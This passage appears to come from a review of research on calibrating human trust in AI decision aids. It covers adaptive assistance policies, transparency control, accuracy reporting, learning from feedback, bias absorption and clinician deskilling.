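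The method distinguished 64 situations by factors such as the type of question, how well the user had done on similar ones, and how much the user enjoyed effortful thinking. It had to learn a value for each of four forms of help in each situation, 256 values in all. The data were 142 people's answers to 24 questions each, an average of about 13 answers per value.

In an experiment with 316 new participants, the policy for accuracy led to more correct decisions than always giving a recommendation and explanation. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking got 75% right with this policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone. In a second experiment, with 964 new participants, the policy also beat giving only explanations and choosing help at random.

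Much of this success came from withholding help when the AI was wrong, which the policy could do because the researchers gave it data on whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this was unrealistic. A deployed system would have only an uncertain estimate of whether the AI was right.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people less inclined to effortful thinking learned more with the policy for learning than with the one for accuracy, but no more than when they always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the second, learning did not differ significantly between the policies overall. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had too few questions to learn from and that the explanations left out how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences.

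Assistance that improves learning can also worsen reliance. In the second experiment, people less inclined to effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. They may have thought about the misleading explanations and found them plausible.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) proposes using reinforcement learning to choose between doing nothing, hinting at an action and giving a memory hint. The policy uses an estimate of the user's mental state and limits, and weighs the benefit of each intervention against its downsides.

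### Controlling transparency

More information can improve decisions, but it takes longer to read. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) therefore built a controller that adjusts transparency to both trust and mental workload. Like the hidden Markov models described earlier, it treats these as hidden states, inferring trust from whether people follow advice and workload from how long they take to respond. It also models how its displays change those states, which lets it plan ahead.

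Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen with help from a robot that was right 70% of the time. Each search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. At low transparency, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended a type of armour. Medium transparency added a sensor reading, and high transparency added seven thermal images.

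The researchers fitted the model to 196 people and tested the controller on another 197. Constant high transparency led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. With the controller, decision quality and response speed fell between those under constant high and constant low transparency, and moved closer to high transparency when designers gave good decisions more weight. The controller therefore lets designers choose how to trade speed against accuracy, but it did not beat either fixed display on both.

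The thermal images were useful because the robot's advice was poor. When it recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds. Wearing heavy armour always took 7 seconds. Without other information, people would have done best to wear heavy armour every time. In most situations, the high-transparency display was also the most likely to move someone from high trust to low trust, which was often an improvement.

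The model's trust states are almost equivalent to following or rejecting the robot's advice. People in the high-trust state followed it 98% of the time, and those in the low-trust state rejected it 99.7% of the time. As with Li and colleagues' model, the states may therefore reflect something other than trust.

### Learning which opinion to follow

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use a bandit to estimate the best answer to each case. Their "trust calibration indicator" compares that estimate with the human's and the AI's opinions and recommends trusting whichever opinions match it.

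They measure success by the *trust calibration distance*, which is the reward a team lost compared with the best possible decisions:

$$T = G - g$$

*G* is the total reward for making the best decision every time, and *g* is the reward the team earned. Omar, who got 820 out of 1,000 answers right in the earlier example, would have a distance of 180, and Ana would have a distance of zero.

This measure also counts losses that better trust could not have prevented. The distance grows when the human and the AI are both wrong, even though neither opinion deserves trust. The measure can be calculated only after the outcomes are known.

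To estimate the best answer, the bandit uses what Henrique and Santos call an augmented context: the facts of the case, the human's and AI's separate opinions, and the team's provisional joint opinion. They compare three algorithms:

- **LinUCB** predicts the reward for each possible answer as a weighted sum of the items in the context. It adds a bonus for answers it has rarely tried in similar cases, and picks the answer with the highest total.
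- **A decision-tree bandit** sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether the AI's confidence is above a certain level.
- **A neural-network bandit** uses a small network with 15 hidden units, which can capture patterns that a weighted sum misses.

Henrique and Santos ran each of the three algorithms 100 times on data from each of three earlier experiments, with the cases in random order. In the first experiment, by Lu and Yin, 1,169 people predicted whether someone would want to see their speed date again. In the second, from Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), 1,096 people estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would break their release terms. In the third, by Reverberi and colleagues, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos.

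The table shows the share of the maximum reward that each approach earned. The first two columns each show one of several experimental groups.

| | Speed dating | Release risk | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% | 60% | 73% |
| Human with AI | 64% | 58% | 69% |
| LinUCB | 96% | 66% | 80% |
| Decision tree | 40% | 68% | 51% |
| Neural network | 81% | 50% | 91% |

Henrique and Santos report reward gains of 10 to 38%. This range matches the best algorithm's gains over the AI alone, which were 38%, 12% and 25% in the groups shown in the table, although another group gained only 7%. The table's gains over humans assisted by AI were larger, at 50%, 17% and 31%.

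All these gains were computed on past data. Nobody saw the indicator, so the results show how well an algorithm could have answered, not whether people would have followed it. A different algorithm performed best on each dataset, and some did worse than the human-AI teams they were meant to help, so a developer would have to find the right algorithm before deployment.

The scoring of release risk also favoured overconfidence. A forecast started with 100 points and lost one for each percentage point between it and the outcome, which counted as 0% or 100%. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores an average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, while a forecast of 0% averages 70. The decision tree may have benefited. Its total was identical in all 100 random orders, as it would be if it had forecast 0% for everyone.

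The colonoscopy data also contained 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 lesions, so the algorithms could have received feedback on the same lesion many times. If they could recognise a lesion from details such as the AI's confidence, they would have scored better than on new patients.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration* (Henrique, May 2026) provides better evidence. In its experiments with 500 participants, people performed significantly better when they could see the indicator while making decisions. The dissertation also warns of risks when people use such signals in their decisions.

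### Whether users respond the same way over time

A policy learned from past interactions works only if people keep responding to help in much the same way. Bhatt and colleagues assume that a person's answer depends on the current case and the current form of help. Their image results suggest that this assumption can be accurate enough within a session of 100 images. Ignoring future interactions also worked for Buçinca and colleagues when they optimised accuracy.

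Noti and Chen found that how often people see advice can strongly affect whether they accept it. Participants first estimated each defendant's risk alone. A policy learned from earlier estimates then showed an algorithm's advice only when it was likely to be more accurate than the participant's estimate, which was 37% of the time. People accepted 74% of this advice. Another group, who saw advice at random times, accepted 68%, but people who always saw it accepted only 31%. The random group's advice was no better timed than constant advice, so people apparently took advice more seriously when it was rare. The learned policy also led to significantly more accurate estimates than constant advice.

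A developer with data only from a system that always gives advice could therefore badly underestimate people's response to occasional advice. The same problem could affect the transparency controller. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to data from people who saw one level of transparency throughout each mission, but the controller could change the level from one building to the next. They acknowledge that these changes might affect trust and workload.

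In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found signs that people develop different strategies for using AI depending on the help they have already seen. The finding was exploratory, but it fits the results of Srinivasan and Thomason, whose users seemed to stop believing supporting explanations that appeared every time.

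Users' responses may settle once they have learned enough. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) proves this for a mathematical model in which an AI recommends medical tests whose results are related. Under the best policy, the AI varies its recommendations at first, so that people learn what each test means, and then recommends a fixed set. An AI that doesn't vary its recommendations enough can do arbitrarily worse than this. With a real assistant, users could have to start learning again when a new model version is released.

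Developers can reduce this uncertainty by adding recent help to the context and collecting new data after a policy changes. They can also design help that depends less on whether users trust a recommendation. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested a system that uses an AI to rule out some actions and lets the user choose among the rest. In an experiment where 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game, players with this help did about 30% better than those without it and over 2% better than the AI alone. Users have to choose for themselves when several options remain, but they can't choose the best action if the AI has removed it.

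## Telling users how the system has performed

A system can show users its performance record and let them decide when to rely on it, instead of choosing what help to give. A performance report can have four parts.

| Part | Example | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Right on 80% of requests" | A sample of the system's output |
| Accuracy by type of task | "95% on emails, 65% on contract summaries" | A large enough sample for each task |
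| The user's own record | "18 of your 23 overrides were right" | This user's decisions |
| Known weaknesses | "Often misses exceptions in long contracts" | Enough errors to find the pattern |

All four need verified outcomes, but only the user's own record needs them for each person separately. A developer can measure accuracy once on test cases and show everyone the same figures.

### Reasons for errors

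In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

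A list of known weaknesses could work as an excuse, because it makes mistakes understandable without telling users how often they happen. Users need both the reason and the rate, as in "It misses an exception in about one long contract in three" rather than "It struggles with long contracts."

### Stated and observed accuracy

Users also see for themselves how accurate a system is, which may differ from the published figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether the observed or the published accuracy matters more. People predicted whether each of 40 speed daters would want to see their date again. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. After 20 predictions, a screen showed how accurate they and the model had been.

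The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some saw no accuracy figure at the start, while others read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time. Everyone saw the same predictions, and a screen halfway through always gave the model's accuracy as 80%. Before that screen, people switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. The accuracy stated at the start explained about 6% of the variation in switch rates before the screen and 1.4% after it.

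In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. After people saw a score of 55%, the difference between a stated accuracy of 60% and one of 90% no longer had a significant effect. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap still had an effect after a score of 55%. An accuracy figure given at launch loses much of its influence once users have seen results for themselves, but it can still affect them.

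People seem to have used the halfway screen mainly to compare the model with themselves. In the first experiment, they agreed with the model more often after the screen, even if they had expected 95% accuracy and found out it was 80%. Only 3.4% of them had matched or beaten the model in the first half, so most had just learned that it was better than they were. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that reports could usefully show the user's accuracy next to the system's on the same cases. The user could then make the comparison that Okamura and Yamada's rule makes automatically.

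Merely showing users an accuracy figure can also raise their trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people judging whether texts were deceptive trusted a machine more when they saw its stated accuracy, even if that was only 50%. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, such as "right 5 times out of 10".

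*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier for users to understand but did not necessarily improve their reliance on the system or the performance of the human-AI team.

### Users who judge a system by whether it agrees with them

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people without a report on a system's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. The task was again speed dating, and the 301 participants got no feedback on accuracy. The first 20 cases were ones on which earlier participants had felt confident. Three versions of the model each got 14 of these right, but one matched the majority's answer on 8, another on 14 and the third on all 20. All three then made identical predictions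 on ten harder cases.

People who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer on the harder cases significantly more often than those who had seen the least. They also thought the model was more accurate, although its accuracy was the same. They followed it more often whether it was right or wrong.

Most people had confidently got 6 of the first 20 cases wrong. The version that always agreed with the majority repeated all six errors. The version that agreed least was right on all six, though it was wrong on six others that most people got right. Users therefore relied least on the version that could have corrected all six errors.

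Reporting the model's accuracy can largely replace this rule of thumb. In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy after the first 20 cases. From then on, that accuracy significantly affected reliance, and the level of agreement did not. This is a strong argument for reporting verified accuracy and against reporting how often a user and a system agree. Users could mistake a message such as "You and the assistant agreed on 92% of cases" for a measure of quality, even though a user and a system also agree when they make the same mistake.

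### Figures for the case at hand

Most of these experiments gave users one accuracy figure for the whole system. In recent studies, researchers have tried to tell users where the system does well and badly. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40, and participants learned after each decision whether their own answer was correct.

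| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups that saw confidence or accuracy for similar people did significantly better than the group without AI. Behzad and colleagues collected the data for that group separately, so the comparison isn't strictly randomised. The statement about 80% accuracy seems to have added very little, since it made people follow the AI more often without significantly improving their scores.

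The figures for similar people came from a second model, trained on the AI's successes and failures. This model sorted people into groups and recorded how often the AI was right about each group. It predicted the AI's errors with only 66% accuracy.

The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's eight errors came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. When the figure was low, the odds that people followed the wrong answer were 39% lower with the confidence score, and 45% lower with the figure for similar people, than with the answer alone. When the figure was misleadingly high, those odds were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score, and 1.9 times as high with the figure for similar people, as with the answer alone. Before showing such figures to users, a developer therefore needs to check how many of the system's errors they would flag.

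Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in each prediction did. This doesn't contradict the income study, because an overall accuracy figure can change how often people follow a system without helping them decide which predictions to follow.

In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) studied a system that asked for help when it was likely to be wrong. They trained a second neural network to predict whether an image classifier's label was correct, an approach they call machine self-assessment. Participants worked with this classifier and with one that used its ordinary confidence scores to decide when to ask for help. Both were right on 80% of the 50 images in a session.

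In the first round, people accepted an average of 4.75 of the ordinary classifier's ten errors but only 2.37 of the self-assessing classifier's, so the over-reliance rate fell from 48% to 24%. The under-reliance rate fell from 23% to 10%, and the combined accuracy of human and machine rose from 90% to 95%. Trust was 34% higher with the self-assessing classifier, and 52% higher in a second round.

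Both classifiers were 80% accurate overall, so that figure would not have shown that one was much more useful to work with. However, each round had only eight participants, all from the laboratory that built the system and all with experience of AI. The images were clear pictures of things like ships and cats, so anyone could easily supply the right label when prompted. Someone who can't read a contract without help would gain less from being asked for the right answer.

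### Describing limitations in advance

Developers often describe a system's limits when someone first uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested five introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions for cancer, with 418 people in the UK. One introduction had no examples. Another showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the AI's assessment. Participants then rated the AI on 15 cases.

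Showing people this weakness had little effect. Those who saw it rated individual cases differently from people who saw no examples, but whether this improved their calibration depended on which measure of accuracy the researchers used. The two groups' general trust in the system did not differ once the researchers controlled for factors such as how readily people trust AI.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person received one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But some of that 31% comes from differences in the AI's accuracy between sets, not differences in people's trust. If everyone gave the AI a rating of 70%, people whose set it got 70% right would look better calibrated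 than people whose set it did worse on. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out which of the AI's assessments were right, so the study is limited in what it can show about experience. The study also measured ratings, not whether people followed the AI's advice. Still, it does not support the idea that one screen of warnings at the start will keep trust calibrated.

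### A week of use by gig drivers

Drivers who find work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash can compare a forecast with what they earn. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 of these drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. The study covered seven days of their real work over two weeks, and 34 drivers completed all seven.

On the first day, drivers who found the estimate accurate rated their trust in the tool about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than those who did not. By the third day the difference had almost disappeared. In interviews, three of seven drivers said their first day or two had affected whether they followed the tool for the rest of the study. A report that arrives after a month may be too late to change that first impression.

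Drivers who saw a range of possible earnings started with more trust (4.2) than those who saw a single figure (3.3). The difference nearly disappeared when the text gave what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn (3.4). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the cautious wording, but that wording was also less personal. Of the 12 drivers who saw the cautious version, 11 finished the week, compared with 7 of the 12 who saw the range alone, so lower trust did not seem to make drivers quit.

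These groups were very small, and the study did not test whether higher trust was better calibrated. It does suggest that users can accept uncertainty when it helps them plan. One driver always earned more than the average estimate, so he treated it as his minimum. He had in effect worked out the estimate's track record himself, which the tool could have shown him.

### "18 of your 23 overrides were right"

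Suppose an assistant gives a user this report at the end of a month. The share is 78%, but 23 cases are few, and the user may have been lucky or unlucky. A *95% Wilson interval* gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the record reasonably well. With *n* verified overrides, a share *p̂* of them right, and *z* = 1.96, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

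For 18 out of 23, this gives 0.74 ± 0.16, so the user might be right from about 58% to 90% of the time. The formula assumes that someone checked every override or a random sample of them. If the system records an outcome only when a customer complains, the record will be misleading however many cases it contains.

Splitting the record by task makes it more useful but less certain.

| Task | Overrides that were right | Share | 95% interval |
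|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| Contract summaries | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44–97% |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 3 of 7 | 43% | 16–75% |
| All tasks | 18 of 23 | 78% | 58–90% |

The user may be worse at judging spreadsheet formulas than the overall 78% suggests. Four of their five bad overrides involved formulas, so they should perhaps check more carefully before rejecting one. But seven cases are too few to be sure, with an interval from 16% to 75%. A report with many categories will also usually contain one that looks bad by chance.

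The system would need around 260 verified overrides to narrow the overall interval to about five percentage points on either side, which would take nearly a year at 23 a month. The system's own accuracy on each task is much easier to estimate, because a developer can combine checked cases from thousands of users. A sensible report would therefore give precise figures for the system on each task and be much more cautious about the individual user.

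Good overrides are also only part of the user's record. Suppose the same user accepted another 277 suggestions that month, and 27 of them were wrong. The user caught 18 of the assistant's 45 errors and accepted the other 60%, which is the over-reliance rate. Telling the user only that "18 of your 23 overrides were right" would sound like praise, even though they missed most of the errors. To report the missed errors, someone has to check a sample of the accepted suggestions.

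In open-ended work, users who override a suggestion can replace one faulty answer with another, so the report should also say whether "right" means that they were right to reject the suggestion or that their replacement was right.

### After a model update

A performance report, like a launch label, can go out of date when the provider updates the model. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, point out that accuracy measured on one dataset is an unreliable guide to performance on different data. Similarly, the old model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the new model's, even on the same data.

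The user's record can become outdated even if the user hasn't changed. In the example, the user overrode 18 of 45 wrong suggestions (40%) and 5 of 255 right ones (2%), so 78% of their overrides were right. Suppose a new version makes only 15 errors in 300 suggestions, and the user overrides wrong and right suggestions at the same rates as before. They will override about 6 of each, so only about half of their overrides will be right. Someone who still remembers the 78% will be too confident about rejecting the new version's suggestions.

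In Yin and colleagues' third experiment, participants saw the model score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. In the second half everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right, but people who had seen different scores still followed the model at different rates. The experiment did not involve an announced update, but it shows that an old score can mislead people who keep acting on it after performance has changed.

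Users may not notice when a system's accuracy changes. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants saw an image-detection system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. These differences had no significant effect on trust. Participants who corrected the system's errors trusted it less than those who only watched, regardless of how its accuracy changed.

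After an update, a report should give the date of the change and keep the old results separate. It should compare the old and new versions on the same test cases, task by task, and list any tasks that got worse first. The programmer in the earlier example needed to know that the new model wrote weaker tests, and an improved overall score could have hidden that. The count of the user's verified overrides should restart at zero, with the earlier record still available under the old version's name.

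### Practical rules

No experiment described here tested a personal record of good and bad overrides over months of real work. The rules below combine the experimental results with the arithmetic above, so developers should test them on their own users.

- Show the system's accuracy on the type of task at hand, and put the user's own accuracy on the same cases next to it when enough of them have verified answers.
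- Give counts before percentages. With only a handful of cases, "3 of 7, too few to judge" is better than "43%".
- Include errors that the user accepted, and never present agreement or acceptance as accuracy.
- State how often a known weakness causes errors, and repeat the warning on the tasks it affects instead of only at the start.
- Before showing confidence scores, check how often the system is wrong when its score is high.
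- Start a new record when the model changes, and show test results for the new version straight away so that users aren't left without a guide.
- Judge the report by whether users accept more right suggestions and fewer wrong ones. Higher trust is not enough, since even a stated accuracy of 50% can produce it.

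## What users learn from their own experience of the system

Users also learn about a system by using it, whether or not it gives them a performance report. How well they learn depends largely on how often they find out whether the system was right.

### When users see every outcome

People can learn fairly quickly to correct for confidence scores that are too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge an AI's answers over 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

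Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence signal.

| Confidence signal | When to believe the AI | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. People found the reversed signal, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of those who saw it were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

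Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which each person translates the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is the weight they give to the AI's confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the confidence score at face value. Someone with a negative *w* treats high confidence as a bad sign. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the surprise, which is the difference between the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and the estimate:

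$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe conditioning in animals. The learning rates *α* can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

On average, participants started with *b* at about 0.6 and *w* at about 0.7. A person with these values would expect the AI to be right 83% of the time when it reported 80% confidence. If the AI is wrong, the person's estimate for the next answer with 80% confidence falls to 75%, based on the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident AI (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*).

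Most people with the overconfident or underconfident AI only had to shift their baseline trust and pay more attention to the AI's confidence score. People with the reversed signal had to make *w*, the weight they gave the score, negative. Those who failed ended with *w* near zero, so they had stopped using the score but had not learned to read it backwards. After the AI made an error, the successful learners changed *w* about 30 times as fast as those who failed.

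The model matched 75% of individual decisions. It probably describes groups better than individuals, because its estimate changes a little after every trial, whereas Biswas and colleagues found that people's stated estimates often don't change at all.

The task was also much easier than judging a real assistant. The signal was clean enough that a perfect learner could be right 97% of the time, and the answer always came immediately. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the answer comes late or never.

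Even with regular feedback, some mistaken beliefs persist. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people revised their view of an AI mostly within the first four to six sets of problems. After 15 sets, they still rated an accurate AI above an equally accurate person. Feedback also did little to correct their estimates of their own performance, which they need to judge when the AI is the better choice.

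### When users see only some outcomes

Outside experiments, what users learn depends on what they choose to do. In 2001 the organisational theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described one consequence, the hot stove effect. People avoid whatever went badly at first, so they never collect the evidence that would correct a bad first impression. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

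Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and 1,000 people each try it three times. Anyone who gets at least two right answers keeps using it and eventually learns its true accuracy. Everyone else gives up.

| Right answers in first three | People | Estimate after three tries | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 384 | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 96 | 33% | 33% |
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
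| Average | | 80% | 75% |

After three tries the average estimate is correct, because the lucky and unlucky starts cancel out. People who were too optimistic then correct their estimates as they keep using the assistant, but the 104 who were pessimistic enough to give up keep their low estimates, so the average falls to 75%. Those 104 also won't notice if the provider later raises the assistant's accuracy to 95%. Lee and See describe the same problem in an operator who switches off a distrusted controller and learns nothing more about it.

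Users who accept answers without checking them will underestimate the system's error rate if they count those answers as right. Suppose someone accepts 200 answers, 20 of them wrong, and checks 20 at random. They will find about two errors. Dividing by the 20 answers they checked gives an error rate of about 10%, which is correct, but dividing by all 200 gives about 1%.

Psychological research suggests that people fill in outcomes they don't see. In a 2007 study by Elwin and colleagues, people decided whether to accept cases and learned the outcomes only of those they accepted. They seemed to assume that the cases they turned down would have turned out as they expected. This didn't make their decisions worse in that task. The same assumption is riskier for users of an AI assistant, because the answers they don't check are the ones they already trust, and each one they count as right strengthens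 that trust. The errors they miss this way are also missing from the system's log.

Users who check only the answers that look suspicious can overestimate how often the assistant is wrong. If a user checks the 20 oddest answers and finds that ten are wrong, they may conclude that the assistant is wrong half the time.

Correcting a system may have a similar effect. People who corrected the image-detection system described earlier trusted it less, whether or not it improved. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports the same pattern for tasks with a right answer, and people who gave feedback also thought the system was less accurate. The pattern did not appear when the feedback was a matter of opinion. Perhaps correcting an error makes it easier to remember than a right answer that needed no attention.

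### Absorbing the system's judgements

Users who never learn the right answer may learn the AI's answer instead. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias.

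Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it labeled pictures "more sad" 65% of the time. The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If nothing in a picture predicts the label, a classifier does best by always giving the more common label. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that label every time. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

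Next, 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the classifier. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the classifier, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's rose from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the sixth. By then they had taken on about three quarters of the classifier's bias.

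Other people influenced participants much less than the AI did. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with a human partner, and human partners did not make them significantly more biased. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human partners, who answered "more sad" 55% of the time, were less biased than the AI. But participants' beliefs about who they were working with also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as a person's, participants answered "more sad" only 55% of the time in the last block. The figure was almost the same when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, though the real human partners had no detectable effect.

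In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Each person did 30 trials with each of three algorithms: an accurate one, a noisy one and a biased one whose estimates were about 25 percentage points too high. People's own estimates averaged 2.7 points too high with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 points when they had worked alone. In a follow-up with five blocks of the biased algorithm, people's estimates were about 5 points too high. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

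In Glickman and Sharot's study, people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. Asking users whether a system has changed their judgement is therefore unlikely to reveal a biased system's influence.

The third task used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results were white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these images. The share choosing the white man rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%.

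Glickman and Sharot repeated the dot and image-generator results in follow-up experiments. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) also found, in several samples of English-speaking adults, that simulated generative AI could amplify people's stereotypes about images of white men and women. It used a different design, so it supports the general idea more than the specific effect sizes. Nobody in Glickman and Sharot's experiments used an AI for longer than a session, and the experiments don't establish how long the bias lasts.

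Absorbing a system's bias can also make the system look better to the user. Lu and Yin's participants judged a model by how often it agreed with them. A user whose judgments move closer to a biased system's will agree with it more often, and may take this as a sign of quality. Their acceptance rate will rise too, although the system has not improved.

### Losing the skill to notice errors

Users can notice many errors only if they could have done the task themselves. If they stop practising, that ability may fade.

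The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

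Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use made doctors less motivated and focused without it. But their study was a before-and-after comparison, and the doctors' workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

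Two other results are hard to interpret. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which would also happen if those centres had been lucky in the first period. And doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, we would expect detection with AI to be at least as high as before. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI has looked good in randomised trials partly because the doctors had already become worse at working without it.

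Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
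| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterward were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This makes a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate (0.69) unlikely, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

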